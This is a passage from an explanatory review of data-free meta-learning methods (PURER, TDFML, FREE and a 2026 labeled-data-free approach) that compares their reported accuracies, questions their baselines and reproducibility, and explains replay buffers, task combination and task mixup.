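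The TDFML paper, which *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence* accepted in September 2025, repeats the comparison with 100 models and adds two datasets, VGG-Flower (flower species) and CUB (bird species). The table gives BEST accuracies (%) on 5-way tasks, with ProtoNet as the learner for both PURER and TDFML.

| Dataset and shots | Random | Hyper-network (DFL2L) | PURER | TDFML |
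|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-FS, 1-shot | 28.59 | 30.43 | 36.26 | 41.91 |
| CIFAR-FS, 5-shot | 34.77 | 36.21 | 52.67 | 58.25 |
| miniImageNet, 1-shot | 25.06 | 27.56 | 30.46 | 33.82 |
| miniImageNet, 5-shot | 28.10 | 30.19 | 41.00 | 43.97 |
| VGG-Flower, 1-shot | 38.39 | 40.02 | 53.90 | 58.23 |
| VGG-Flower, 5-shot | 48.18 | 50.22 | 68.01 | 72.22 |
| CUB, 1-shot | 26.26 | 28.33 | 31.62 | 37.93 |
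| CUB, 5-shot | 29.89 | 31.24 | 45.36 | 49.54 |

TDFML beats PURER by 3 to 6 points and Random by 9 to 24 points. Both inversion methods also beat the hyper-network in every case. These leads depend on keeping the right checkpoint, because PURER's accuracy falls as training goes on. Its LAST score on 1-shot CIFAR-FS tasks is 27.01%, below Random.

Hu and colleagues also tested a setup closer to real use, with four models downloaded from public repositories. The models had different architectures and were trained on different datasets. The test tasks came from four further datasets of aircraft, hand-drawn sketches, textures and everyday objects. TDFML scored 40.82% with one shot and 52.55% with five, ahead of PURER at 35.78% and 47.12%. The comparison has no Random baseline, so it doesn't show whether the downloaded models helped. Random's score varies widely between datasets, and is 13 points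 higher on VGG-Flower than on miniImageNet with one shot and 20 points higher with five.

### How good is training from scratch?

The Random baseline scored 21.59% on 5-shot CIFAR-FS tasks in the PURER paper and 34.77% in the TDFML paper. Both papers use the same network, dataset and number of classes, so the difference probably comes from how long the network trains on the support set.

In the PURER paper, Random means random starting weights followed by the same single step of gradient descent that every other method uses to adapt. A network learns almost nothing in one step from random weights, and the scores are barely above chance. Giving the network five photographs of each class instead of one did not raise them. In the TDFML paper, Random means a classifier trained from scratch on the support set, and the extra photographs raise its score by six points.

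In *Labeled-Data-Free Meta-Learning* (July 2026), Lei Sun, Yusuke Tanaka and Tomoharu Iwata also trained a Conv4 from scratch on each support set, and it did even better on miniImageNet.

| Random baseline on 5-way tasks (%) | CIFAR-FS, 1-shot | CIFAR-FS, 5-shot | miniImageNet, 1-shot | miniImageNet, 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PURER paper (2023) | 21.65 | 21.59 | 22.45 | 23.48 |
| FREE and TDFML papers | 28.59 | 34.77 | 25.06 | 28.10 |
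| *Labeled-Data-Free Meta-Learning* (2026) | not tested | not tested | 28.1 | 37.2 |

On 5-shot miniImageNet tasks, PURER therefore leads its own baseline by 17 points, the TDFML paper's baseline by 13, and the 2026 baseline by less than four. TDFML's lead similarly shrinks from 16 points to seven. Comparing scores across papers is rough, because Sun and colleagues tested on only part of the usual 20 test classes. Even so, a fair test of what the source models contribute has to train the from-scratch network for as many steps as it can benefit from, and the 2023 comparison did not.

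Other baselines have similar problems. One in the FREE paper is the most accurate single source model, which Wei and colleagues say predicts the query set directly. Without the support set, a model has no way to match label numbers to the new classes, so it should score 20% on average regardless of the number of shots. But the baseline's accuracy on CUB rose from 24.16% with one shot to 29.16% with five, so it probably adapted to the support set in some way.

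The same paper reports exactly the same scores and margins of error as the PURER paper for optimal-transport fusion and PURER, but different scores for Random, averaging and the hyper-network. Wei and colleagues seem to have reused the first set of results and produced the others themselves. Their table shows optimal-transport fusion five points ahead of averaging on 1-shot CIFAR-FS tasks, but the two methods probably used different pools of pre-trained models. In the PURER paper, fusion leads by one point.

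The main comparisons in the PURER, FREE and TDFML papers also omit a simple baseline that requires no merging or inversion of source models. It removes the last layer of one source model, uses the rest to turn each image into a vector, and gives each query image the label of the support image with the closest vector. Sun and colleagues found that this reached 28.8% accuracy on miniImageNet with one shot and 39.2% with five, slightly better than training from scratch.

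### A re-run by another group

The published results for PURER, BiDf-MKD, FREE and TDFML all come from overlapping groups of authors. Sun and colleagues, who are outside these groups, re-ran FREE, which had reported the fastest inversion. They followed the usual design of 100 Conv4 source models, a Conv4 learner and 600 test tasks, and used miniImageNet, tieredImageNet (a larger selection from ImageNet) and Omniglot (handwritten characters). The table gives accuracies (%), and its last column shows their own method, which also uses unlabelled images.

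| Test tasks | Trained from scratch | Nearest neighbour on one source model's features | FREE | Sun and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| miniImageNet, 5-way 1-shot | 28.1 | 28.8 | 25.2 | 33.6 |
| miniImageNet, 5-way 5-shot | 37.2 | 39.2 | 35.8 | 48.7 |
| tieredImageNet, 5-way 1-shot | 29.6 | 31.7 | 23.7 | 34.8 |
| tieredImageNet, 5-way 5-shot | 38.2 | 32.7 | 35.1 | 48.1 |
| Omniglot, 5-way 1-shot | 50.2 | 41.5 | 41.3 | 72.5 |
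| Omniglot, 5-way 5-shot | 73.6 | 52.3 | 55.4 | 87.5 |
| Omniglot, 20-way 1-shot | 23.9 | 36.4 | 32.1 | 65.1 |
| Omniglot, 20-way 5-shot | 43.8 | 52.8 | 48.9 | 85.3 |

FREE scored below training from scratch, which uses no source models, in six of the eight settings. It did better only on the 20-way Omniglot tasks, by eight points with one shot and five points with five shots. On the 5-way 5-shot Omniglot tasks, it scored 18 points below training from scratch.

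Wei and colleagues reported that FREE reached 33.03% with one shot and 45.45% with five on miniImageNet, beating their Random baseline by eight and 17 points. In the re-run, FREE trails the baseline by three points with one shot and one point with five. The baseline scored three points higher than in the original report with one shot and nine points higher with five, while FREE scored eight and ten points lower.

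Several differences in set-up could account for FREE's lower scores. Sun and colleagues split the test classes into two groups, drawing their unlabelled images from one and their test tasks from the other. FREE was therefore tested on fewer and possibly harder classes, but so was the network trained from scratch, and its scores went up. Poor source models are an unlikely cause, because the 100 miniImageNet models averaged 78.3% accuracy on their own tasks and only three fell below 50%.

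Training length and checkpoint choice are more plausible causes. Sun and colleagues report that FREE took 10.4 hours to train on miniImageNet, while Wei and colleagues timed only the inversion, at 0.41 hours on a different graphics card. If the learner trained for much longer in the re-run, or if Sun and colleagues kept its final state where Wei and colleagues kept its best, forgetting could explain a loss of this size. PURER with ProtoNet loses six and ten points between its BEST and LAST scores on the same tasks. This explanation is only a guess, because FREE also trains on recombined old tasks, which guards against forgetting.

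Sun and colleagues were presenting a competing method, so they had less reason than FREE's designers to tune FREE well. Their re-run is therefore weak evidence that FREE does not work, but strong evidence that its published accuracy is hard to reproduce. Even if Wei and colleagues' figures are right, FREE's leads over training from scratch are smaller than reported. Its published miniImageNet scores are above the 2026 from-scratch baseline by about five points with one shot and eight with five.

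### The gap to real data

Hu and colleagues trained the same TDFML learners on real training data to measure how much accuracy the learners lose by training on synthetic images. The figures are accuracies (%) on real 5-way tasks.

| Learner and training data | CIFAR-FS, 1-shot | CIFAR-FS, 5-shot | miniImageNet, 1-shot | miniImageNet, 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANIL, real | 49.55 | 64.42 | 42.60 | 59.24 |
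| ANIL, synthetic | 40.39 | 55.31 | 32.58 | 43.63 |
| ProtoNet, real | 50.86 | 67.62 | 44.22 | 62.23 |
| ProtoNet, synthetic | 41.91 | 58.25 | 33.82 | 43.97 |

Synthetic tasks fall short of real data by about nine points on CIFAR-FS, ten on 1-shot miniImageNet, and 16 to 18 on 5-shot miniImageNet. With ProtoNet, they close 60% of the gap between the TDFML paper's Random baseline and the real-data score on 1-shot CIFAR-FS, 71% on 5-shot CIFAR-FS, and just under half on miniImageNet.

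MiniImageNet photographs have nearly seven times as many pixels as CIFAR-FS ones, so inversion has more detail to recover from source models that are no larger. The 5-shot results suggest that this makes the learner's features worse. Moving from one photograph per class to five adds 18 points when ProtoNet trains on real miniImageNet data, but only ten when it trains on synthetic data. On CIFAR-FS, the same change adds 16 to 17 points with either kind of training. Extra photographs make each prototype a better estimate of its class's average position, but they cannot separate two classes whose vectors overlap.

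The real-data scores that Hu and colleagues call an ideal upper bound for data-free meta-learning are a bound only for this set-up. Snell and colleagues' original ProtoNet scored five to six points higher on miniImageNet than the one Hu and colleagues trained on real data. Someone with the real data could also train a better learner, so lacking that data lowers scores somewhat more than these gaps suggest.

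An experiment in the PURER paper seems to contradict these findings, because the data-free learner beats one trained on real photographs. Hu and colleagues trained MAML on as many real images as PURER keeps synthetic ones, about 20 per class. On 5-way CIFAR-FS tasks, MAML scored 34.18% with one shot and 41.20% with five, while PURER scored 38.66% and 51.95%. On 10-way 5-shot tasks, MAML scored 21.04% and PURER 36.19%.

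Both results can hold because the two experiments used very different amounts of real data. MAML trained on about 20 of the 600 photographs per class in CIFAR-FS. The TDFML paper describes no such limit for its ANIL learner trained on real data, which reached 64.42% on 5-shot tasks, compared with 41.20% for MAML on the small dataset. PURER's 51.95% falls between the two.

PURER also had indirect access to the full dataset, because its source models had trained on all the photographs of their classes and inversion passes on some of what they learned. Hu and colleagues give two other reasons for PURER's advantage. It keeps changing its images as it trains, while MAML saw the same few photographs in every episode and could overfit to them. PURER also makes its tasks progressively harder. The experiment therefore supports using source models when the alternative is a very small labelled dataset.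 It does not show that synthetic images are better for training than the same number of new photographs.

### Calibration at test time

Hu and colleagues designed PURER's test-time calibration, which brings the features of real and synthetic images of the same new class closer together, to narrow the gap after training. Once the learner has adapted to the real support set S, the calibration adjusts its feature extractor φ to minimise

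$$\mathcal{L}_{cal} = -\sum_{x\in S}\,\sum_{\hat{x}^{+}} \log \frac{\exp\!\big(\phi(x)^{\top}\phi(\hat{x}^{+})/\tau\big)}{\sum_{\hat{x}}\exp\!\big(\phi(x)^{\top}\phi(\hat{x})/\tau\big)}$$

Here x is a real photograph, x̂⁺ is a synthetic image with the same label, and x̂ ranges over all the synthetic images. The product φ(x)ᵀφ(x̂) is large when the two images have similar features. The parameter τ, set to 0.1, controls how sharply the loss distinguishes close matches from distant ones. The loss falls when a real photograph of a fox has features closer to those of synthetic foxes than to those of synthetic trains. Afterwards the method freezes φ and trains a new last layer on the real support set.

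The adjustment of φ can hardly account for the two to three points that the whole procedure adds on miniImageNet. Hu and colleagues adjust φ with a single Adam step at a learning rate of 0.00001, which moves each weight by at most that amount. They train the new last layer for 100 iterations at a rate a thousand times higher. Ordinary adaptation in PURER is only one gradient step, so the improvement probably comes mostly from training the last layer for longer. Hu and colleagues tested the procedure only as a whole. Comparing it with training a new last layer without any synthetic images would show how much the calibration adds.

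The longer training also makes PURER's comparison with its baselines less even. The PURER paper mentions only the ordinary adaptation for Random, and a network with random features would also gain something from a properly trained last layer.

### Real images with borrowed labels

The method in *Labeled-Data-Free Meta-Learning* avoids inversion by using the source models to label real images. The user needs a small set of images of the right general type. Someone trying to classify new species of beetle might have a hundred photographs of other insects that nobody has identified. The method has four steps for 5-way tasks:

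1. Collect 100 unlabelled images. None needs to belong to a class that any source model knows, or to a class in the target tasks.
2. Run every source model on all 100 images and store its soft labels. Each source model thus turns the same images into a different labelled dataset.
3. To make a training task, pick a source model and split its labelled images at random into 25 for the support set and 75 for the query set.
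4. Adapt the learner to the support set, then train it to reproduce the source model's soft labels on the query set, giving more weight to tasks whose labels look reliable.

With 100 source models, the labelling takes 10,000 forward passes and no backpropagation. Training took 0.1 hours on miniImageNet, compared with 10.4 hours for FREE in the same experiments.

ProtoNet needs a small change, because an image now belongs partly to every class. The prototype of class k becomes a weighted average of the support images' vectors:

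$$c_k = \frac{\sum_{x\in S} M_k(x)\, f_\theta(x)}{\sum_{x\in S} M_k(x)}$$

M_k(x) is the probability that source model M gives to class k for image x. Suppose the source model trained on apples, clocks, foxes, trains and tulips gives a photograph of a lion a 70% probability of being a fox. The lion then counts 0.7 towards the prototype for "fox" and very little towards the other four. Although the label is wrong, it groups the lion with other images that the source model classifies as fox-like. The learner therefore practises sorting real photographs into visually related groups from a few examples, which is close to what the test tasks require. Soft labels seem to help here, as they do with inverted images. When Sun and colleagues replaced the soft labels on the query set with the single most likely class, 1-shot accuracy on miniImageNet fell from 33.6% to 29.1%, though the margins of error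 on these figures are one to two and a half points.

On 5-way miniImageNet tasks, the method reached 33.6% accuracy with one shot and 48.7% with five. Both the images and the source models contribute to this accuracy. PsCo, which meta-learns from the same kind of unlabelled images but uses no source models, scored 31.7% and 38.5%, so using the source models' labels adds about two points with one shot and ten with five.

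Sun and colleagues report improvements of 8.4 to 36.4 points over existing data-free methods, but they measured these against their own re-run of FREE. Their advantage is much smaller against the scores published in the original data-free papers. On miniImageNet, TDFML's published one-shot accuracy of 33.82% matches theirs within the margins of error, and its five-shot accuracy of 43.97% is about five points below their 48.7%. At 48.7%, their 2026 method would close roughly a quarter of the 18-point gap between synthetic and real training data for ProtoNet, if the different test classes do not distort the comparison.

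On CIFAR-FS, the method scores below published data-free results. Sun and colleagues tested it with a pool in which half the source models came from miniImageNet, and it scored 35.3% with one shot and 45.1% with five. TDFML reports 41.91% and 58.25% with a pool trained entirely on CIFAR-FS. The mixed pool makes the task harder (FREE scored 26.2% and 37.6% in the same experiment), so the comparison does not show which method is better. The method also had unlabelled images from the same dataset as the test tasks. The borrowed labels are likely to help less when the user's unlabelled images differ more from the target classes.

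## Why does accuracy fall during training, and do combined and mixed tasks prevent it?

A learner trained on PURER's synthetic images gets better at real few-shot tasks for a while and then gets worse. In the TDFML paper, Hu and colleagues measured this decline as the difference between BEST and LAST accuracy. The table gives both (in %) for PURER on real 5-way tasks, next to the Random baseline.

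| Dataset and shots | ANIL, BEST | ANIL, LAST | ProtoNet, BEST | ProtoNet, LAST | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-FS, 1-shot | 35.31 | 26.40 | 36.26 | 27.01 | 28.59 |
| CIFAR-FS, 5-shot | 51.63 | 41.24 | 52.67 | 40.53 | 34.77 |
| miniImageNet, 1-shot | 30.20 | 23.05 | 30.46 | 24.00 | 25.06 |
| miniImageNet, 5-shot | 40.78 | 29.60 | 41.00 | 31.32 | 28.10 |
| VGG-Flower, 1-shot | 51.34 | 45.02 | 53.90 | 47.12 | 38.39 |
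| VGG-Flower, 5-shot | 67.26 | 62.54 | 68.01 | 64.51 | 48.18 |
| CUB, 1-shot | 31.29 | 25.05 | 31.62 | 27.23 | 26.26 |
| CUB, 5-shot | 43.34 | 32.08 | 45.36 | 35.32 | 29.89 |

Every learner loses accuracy during training. The smallest loss is 3.5 points, on 5-shot VGG-Flower tasks, and the largest is 12.1 points, on 5-shot CIFAR-FS tasks, both with ProtoNet. In five of the eight 1-shot results, the learner ends training less accurate than Random, so a user who trained to the end would have done better without the source models. To stop at the right moment, the user would need validation images, which they don't have.

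### Why the decline happens

PURER trains its learner on images while it is still optimising them, so early tasks are little more than noise and later ones are clearer. The tasks also get harder, because whenever the learner stops improving, PURER pushes the images towards ones the learner gets wrong. Each update overwrites the previous images, so the learner never trains on an old task again.

Hu and colleagues call this change task-distribution shift. The learner should do well on average over many kinds of task, but the gradient step at iteration t lowers the loss only on tasks from p̂ₜ(T), the distribution of pseudo-tasks at that iteration. Nothing preserves what the learner gained from earlier steps, so its weights drift towards values that work well on the latest images.

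Forgetting is also a problem in continual learning, which trains one model on a sequence of tasks. The most similar setting is continual meta-learning, where a meta-learner receives a stream of real tasks whose distribution changes over time. The method does not cause this change, and old tasks may become permanently unavailable. In data-free meta-learning, the distribution shifts because the method's own images change. The source models stay available throughout, so the method could recreate an old task at any time by running another inversion.

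Overfitting could also explain the fall in accuracy. In the PURER paper, Hu and colleagues trained a version without the mechanism that makes tasks harder. Its accuracy reached a lower peak and then began to decline, which they attributed to overfitting to tasks of a single difficulty. The later paper instead attributes the decline to tasks that change too much.

An experiment in the TDFML paper helps to decide between them. When a version of TDFML trained only on newly generated tasks, its accuracy on 5-shot CIFAR-FS tasks fell from 50.31% to 39.22%, about as much as PURER's. Yet TDFML finishes optimising its images before the learner trains on them, so its tasks do not start out as noise. An earlier version of the paper reports the same scores but gives a generation loss with no term for difficulty. If that formula is complete, accuracy fell even though the tasks became neither clearer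 nor harder during training.

Both methods give the learner only a few tasks at a time, each with its own small set of images, so it can fit the peculiarities of those tasks and lose features that would help on others. When Hu and colleagues added mislabelled models to PURER's pool, peak accuracy dropped, but the later decline became milder. This also fits the explanation, because the added tasks were wrong but made the training set more varied.

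### Replaying stored tasks

The usual remedy for forgetting is to keep some old data and train on it again. TDFML stores up to 20 pseudo-tasks in a buffer. If each task has 100 images of 32 × 32 pixels, the full buffer holds 2,000 images, about six megabytes at one byte per pixel value.

The method uses reservoir sampling to choose which tasks stay in the buffer. The first 20 tasks fill it. For each later task i, the method draws a random integer j between 1 and i. If j is 20 or less, the new task replaces the one in position j. Otherwise, the method discards the new task.

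This rule gives every task so far the same chance of being in the buffer. Task i enters with probability 20/i. When the next task arrives, it enters with probability 20/(i + 1) and then hits any particular position with probability 1/20, so a stored task survives with probability i/(i + 1). After n tasks, the chance that task i is still there is

$$\frac{20}{i}\cdot\frac{i}{i+1}\cdot\frac{i+1}{i+2}\cdots\frac{n-1}{n} = \frac{20}{n}$$

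The chance that task i is in the buffer does not depend on i. After 300 tasks, the first and the 299th each have a one in 15 chance. A first-in-first-out buffer would hold only the latest 20 tasks, so its contents would drift along with the generated tasks.

Replay alone barely helps. Adding the replay buffer to the bare version of TDFML raised LAST accuracy on CIFAR-FS from 26.76% to 28.33% with one shot and from 39.22% to 41.54% with five. Replay should have helped more if forgetting old tasks were the learner's only problem. Hu and colleagues attribute the small gain to a lack of diversity. The buffer holds 20 fixed groups of five classes, and a learner can overfit to these as it does to new ones.

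### Combining classes from different tasks

TDFML gets more out of the same 20 tasks by building new ones from their parts. Task combination makes an N-way task as follows:

1. Pick a stored task at random, then pick one of its classes at random.
2. If the new task already contains that class, draw again.
3. Otherwise add the class, with its stored support and query images, and give it the next free number.
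4. Repeat until the new task has N classes.

One task might take its apple images from source model 12, its whale images from model 40 and its bus images from model 71. Hu and colleagues had already mixed classes this way in BiDf-MKD, under the name task memory replay, because they considered 100 source models too few to represent the range of possible tasks.

Combining classes from different stored tasks greatly increases the number of possible tasks. Two stored tasks with no class in common have ten classes in total, which can form 252 different 5-way tasks. If each source model's classes are a random five of the 64, a buffer of 20 tasks covers about 51 different classes on average, which can form about 2.3 million of the 7,624,512 possible 5-way tasks. But combining adds no images, and each class keeps the same 20 or so until a new task replaces it in the buffer.

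Regrouping classes also pushes the learner towards more general features. If it sees apples only with clocks, foxes, trains and tulips, it can recognise them by a few cues that happen to work in that group. Combination puts apples with pears in one task and tomatoes in another, so the learner needs features that work there too. The benefit is limited because the synthetic apples come from a model that only had to tell apples from its other four classes, and the features that do this may not distinguish apples from pears.

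Different source models often share classes, so a combined task could contain the same class under two labels. If models 12 and 40 both learned foxes, for example, the learner might have to distinguish one model's foxes from the other's. With 20 stored tasks of random classes, this would happen in about one combined task in seven. The redraw in step 2 prevents it only if the method compares classes by name. An experimenter who trained the source models knows the names, but Hu and colleagues do not say whether their check uses them. Comparing names could also fail for downloaded models, because two publishers might call the same class "fox" and "red fox".

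Such a task would do some harm. If the learner represents the two sets of foxes alike, its best prediction for a fox gives each label half the probability, and the loss on those images cannot fall below ln 2, about 0.69. It can do better only by learning features that separate the two sets, such as textures specific to each source model. Any combined task allows the same shortcut to a lesser degree, because images from different models may differ in texture as well as in content. No experiment measures how much this matters, but the gains from combining tasks suggest that the harm does not outweigh the benefit.

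### Mixing two classes into one

Task mixup goes further and creates classes that no source model learned. The method picks a random layer l of the learner, among those that do not adapt to each task. In ProtoNet this can be any layer, and in ANIL any but the last. MAML adapts every layer, so there the method mixes the input images instead. It also draws a weight λ between 0 and 1. For each new class e, it picks two stored tasks and one class from each, c₁ and c₂, and averages their representations at layer l:

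$$h_e^{(l)} = \lambda\, h_{c_1}^{(l)} + (1-\lambda)\, h_{c_2}^{(l)}$$

Suppose the chosen layer turns a synthetic fox into the vector (2, 0, 4) and a synthetic train into (0, 6, 2), and λ is 0.75. The mixed vector is

$$0.75\,(2,0,4) + 0.25\,(0,6,2) = (1.5,\;1.5,\;3.5)$$

The method mixes the support and query images of the two classes in pairs like this one, with the same λ, and passes the results through the remaining layers. The mixed examples all get the same new label, and the learner must recognise the query examples of this three-quarters-fox class from its support examples. Because the learner processes images from two classes for every mixed class, a training step takes up to twice as much computation as with combination.

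The weight λ comes from a U-shaped Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution. About 41% of draws lie within 0.1 of 0 or 1, compared with 20% for a uniform distribution, and only 13% lie between 0.4 and 0.6. One of the two parent classes therefore dominates most mixed classes. When λ is 0 or 1, mixup is the same as combination.

Hu and colleagues chose a U-shaped distribution to make the mixed classes more varied, but the choice matters little. On CIFAR-FS, it gave 41.91% with one shot and 58.25% with five, against 41.20% and 57.80% for the uniform distribution. They also tried Beta(2, 0.5) and Beta(0.5, 2), which lean towards one parent or the other. These two settings are equivalent because the method picks the parents in random order, yet they scored 57.24% and 57.44% with five shots. A difference of 0.2 points can therefore arise by chance, and the half-point advantage of the U shape could also be chance.

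Like a combined task, a mixed task can only use hard labels, because no source model has an output for a mixture of 75% fox and 25% train. When the mixing happens in a hidden layer, there isn't even an image to give a source model, only a vector inside the learner. Ordinary mixup can label an example with those proportions because both classes belong to one classification problem and share a list of labels. Here the classes come from different tasks with separate numbering, so the mixture gets a new label.

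Mixed tasks are often harder than combined ones. Hu and colleagues plotted both kinds with t-SNE, a method for drawing high-dimensional points on a plane. Classes in combined tasks formed separate clusters, while classes in mixed tasks overlapped. One reason may lie in how the method picks parents. It avoids using the same pair twice in a task, but it can use the same class in two pairs. If one new class is 75% fox and 25% train, and another is 75% fox and 25% clock, mixing in the learner's last layer puts their ProtoNet prototypes at a distance of

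$$c_{e_1} - c_{e_2} = 0.25\,\big(c_{\text{train}} - c_{\text{clock}}\big)$$

The two classes are only a quarter as far apart as trains and clocks, while the foxes in both vary nearly as much as before. With 100 stored classes to draw from, about a third of mixed 5-way tasks would include classes with the same parent.

### What each part contributes

TDFML alternates between two kinds of training. In the first, it generates new tasks from source models that a separate mechanism selects from the pool, offers each task to the buffer, and trains on the new tasks with soft labels. In the second, it builds combined or mixed tasks from the buffer and trains on them with hard labels. In the algorithm as first published, each iteration uses new tasks with probability 0.4 and the buffer with probability 0.6.

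Hu and colleagues added the parts one at a time, using ProtoNet on 5-way CIFAR-FS tasks. Interpolation means combination here.

| Version | 1-shot, BEST | 1-shot, LAST | 5-shot, BEST | 5-shot, LAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks only | 35.34 | 26.76 | 50.31 | 39.22 |
| + buffer | 36.02 | 28.33 | 51.23 | 41.54 |
| + buffer and interpolation | 38.76 | 38.42 | 54.91 | 53.52 |
| + buffer, interpolation and soft labels | 40.80 | 40.28 | 57.11 | 55.69 |

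Interpolation raises BEST accuracy by three to four points and LAST accuracy by ten to twelve, leaving them 0.3 points apart with one shot and 1.4 with five. Soft labels then add about two points to both BEST and LAST accuracy in each setting, but they don't make training more stable.

Accuracy stays stable across datasets. With combination and ProtoNet, LAST accuracy was 0.5 to 1.7 points below BEST in all eight settings of the first table, and with ANIL it was 0.4 to 2.8 points below. With the four models from public repositories, TDFML lost about one point between BEST and LAST on 5-shot tasks, while PURER lost more than seven. Someone without validation images can therefore train TDFML for a fixed number of iterations and expect accuracy near its best.

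Mixing tasks is less clearly useful than combining them. The next table compares ways of using the buffer on the same tasks, and all of them use soft labels for the new tasks.

| Tasks built from the buffer | 1-shot, BEST | 1-shot, LAST | 5-shot, BEST | 5-shot, LAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combination | 40.80 | 40.28 | 57.11 | 55.69 |
| Mixup | 39.67 | 39.04 | 54.02 | 53.19 |
| Combination for 4,000 iterations, then mixup | 41.91 | 41.78 | 58.25 | 56.12 |
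| 80% combination and 20% mixup throughout | 41.43 | 41.02 | 58.21 | 57.62 |

Mixup alone scores about one point below combination alone with one shot and three points below with five. Only the versions that use both beat combination alone, by about one point in BEST accuracy. The margins of error are 0.7 to 0.8 points, so the gain is barely larger than chance in the choice of test tasks could produce. The gain also appears on miniImageNet, where adding mixup after combination raised BEST accuracy from 32.61% to 33.82% with one shot and from 42.93% to 43.97% with five.

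Hu and colleagues attribute the sequence's success to its order, in which the learner starts with the easier combined tasks and moves on to the harder mixed ones. The last row of the table, from an earlier version of the paper, is evidence against this. A constant blend of the two kinds of task matched the sequence in 5-shot BEST accuracy and beat it by 1.5 points in LAST accuracy. Having both easy and hard tasks seems to matter more than their order.

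The size of the buffer matters more than the choice between these blends. A buffer of one task leaves nothing to combine, and 5-shot accuracy was 48.13% BEST and 40.12% LAST, much like having no buffer. Ten tasks gave 53.99% and 50.32%, and 20 gave 57.11% and 55.69%. The paper presents 20 tasks as a small budget that is good enough, and it is, but accuracy was still rising at that size, the largest Hu and colleagues tried. By the earlier estimate, ten random tasks cover about 36 of the 64 classes and 20 cover about 51, so a buffer of 50 or 100 might well do better. That would take up at most about 30 megabytes.

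### Comparison with other ways of adding variety

Hu and colleagues tested whether three simpler changes to the training tasks could have the same effect. Each method alters one task at a time. Standard augmentation alters the images, Meta-MaxUp makes several altered versions of a task and trains on the one with the highest loss, and Meta-Augmentation changes the labels. The figures below are for 5-way 5-shot tasks.

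| Technique | CIFAR-FS, BEST | CIFAR-FS, LAST | miniImageNet, BEST | miniImageNet, LAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.23 | 41.54 | 40.12 | 31.46 |
| Standard augmentation | 52.43 | 41.40 | 41.32 | 32.37 |
| Meta-MaxUp | 53.43 | 41.74 | 42.32 | 32.07 |
| Meta-Augmentation | 52.63 | 40.41 | 41.52 | 31.29 |
| Task combination | 57.11 | 55.69 | 42.93 | 41.28 |
| "Task MixUp" | 58.25 | 56.12 | 43.97 | 42.88 |

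None of the three augmentations that alter one task at a time prevents the decline. Their LAST accuracies are all within about a point of the result with no augmentation, while those in the two interpolation rows are 10 to 15 points higher. These augmentations leave the learner with the same groups of classes, so it can still overfit to them.

The rows are not fully comparable. The "Task MixUp" row reports results for combination followed by mixup, and mixup alone would score 54.02% and 53.19% on CIFAR-FS. The row with no augmentation matches TDFML without soft labels, while both interpolation rows include them. Combination without soft labels scored 54.91% and 53.52% on CIFAR-FS, so when neither method uses soft labels, its lead over no augmentation in LAST accuracy is 12 points instead of 14.

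The BEST figures for the three rival techniques improve on no augmentation by exactly the same amount on CIFAR-FS and miniImageNet. The gain on each dataset is 1.20 points for standard augmentation, 2.20 for Meta-MaxUp and 1.40 for Meta-Augmentation. The 1-shot gains also match across the two datasets, at 1.00, 2.00 and 1.30 respectively. Separate measurements with margins of error around 0.7 would almost never agree like this, so these BEST figures deserve little weight. The LAST figures show no such pattern, and the case for interpolation rests mainly on them.

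Another result casts more doubt on whether combining tasks prevents the fall in accuracy. BiDf-MKD trains on recombined old tasks, yet in the TDFML paper's black-box test it lost 20 points between BEST and LAST on 5-shot CIFAR-FS tasks, while TDFML lost one. PURER, which replays nothing, lost 11 points in the same test, from 45.56% to 34.51%. BiDf-MKD may do so much worse than TDFML because its first-in-first-out buffer limits it to recombining recent tasks, but it also differs in training with MAML and in how it generates query images. Replacing its buffer with reservoir sampling, and changing nothing else, would show whether the way it chooses stored tasks explains the difference.

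### Where the idea came from

Task mixup adapts MLTI, a method for learning from real data when there are few tasks. Yao, Zhang and Finn (2021) proposed MLTI in *Meta-Learning with Fewer Tasks through Task Interpolation* to help in fields such as medical imaging, where privacy makes it hard to gather data on many diseases and a meta-learner may memorise the few tasks it has.

When tasks share a set of labels, such as predicting the same property for different groups of chemical compounds, MLTI mixes both the representations and the labels of two tasks. When tasks have different classes, as in miniImageNet, it pairs each class of one task with a class of another, mixes their representations and gives the result a new label. TDFML adopted this second rule with two changes. MLTI draws its classes without replacement from just two tasks, so no class appears in two mixtures, while TDFML can draw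 from the whole buffer. MLTI also sometimes mixes classes within the same task.

Yao and colleagues tested MLTI on a version of miniImageNet with only 12 training classes. It raised ProtoNet's 5-way accuracy from 36.26% to 41.36% with one shot and from 50.72% to 55.34% with five. MetaMix, which mixes examples within single tasks, reached 39.67% and 53.10%. The baseline could already form 792 tasks by combining any five of the 12 classes, so MLTI's gain of about five points is in addition to the benefit of combining classes.

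In TDFML, mixing adds about one point on top of combination. The number of classes may explain much of the difference. Yao and colleagues found that MLTI helped less on miniImageNet as they allowed more training classes, and a pool of 100 source models covers nearly all of the 64 available classes. The benefit did not shrink on DermNet, a collection of skin-disease photographs, and they suggest this is because miniImageNet's training tasks are more closely related to its test tasks.

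### Does the theory cover synthetic tasks?

Yao and colleagues also gave a mathematical argument for why mixing tasks helps. They analyse a two-layer network that sorts examples into two classes. Let h be an example's hidden representation and φᵢ the last-layer weights for task i, and suppose there are |I| tasks with n examples each. To second order, the loss on mixed tasks is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mixed}} \approx \mathcal{L}_{\text{original}}(\bar{\lambda}) + \frac{c}{n|I|}\sum_{i,k}\psi\big(h_{i,k}^{\top}\phi_i\big)\;\phi_i^{\top}\hat{\Sigma}\,\phi_i$$

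The first term is the loss on the original tasks, with their representations scaled by an average weight λ̄. The second is a penalty, where c is a positive constant and Σ̂ is the average of hhᵀ over the examples of all tasks. The factor ψ(u) = eᵘ/(1 + eᵘ)² is largest when the network is unsure of its answer. Mixing therefore acts like a penalty on large last-layer weights, and it is strongest in directions where the representations are large.

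The second result uses this penalty to limit how far the loss on the training tasks can be from the expected loss on new ones. If γ is a cap on the penalty, then with probability 1 − δ, and leaving out constant factors, the gap is at most

$$\max\!\Big\{\big(\tfrac{\gamma}{\rho}\big)^{1/4},\big(\tfrac{\gamma}{\rho}\big)^{1/2}\Big\}\Big(\sqrt{\tfrac{R+U}{n}}+\sqrt{\tfrac{R+U}{|I|}}\Big)+\sqrt{\tfrac{\log(|I|/\delta)}{n}}+\sqrt{\tfrac{\log(1/\delta)}{|I|}}$$

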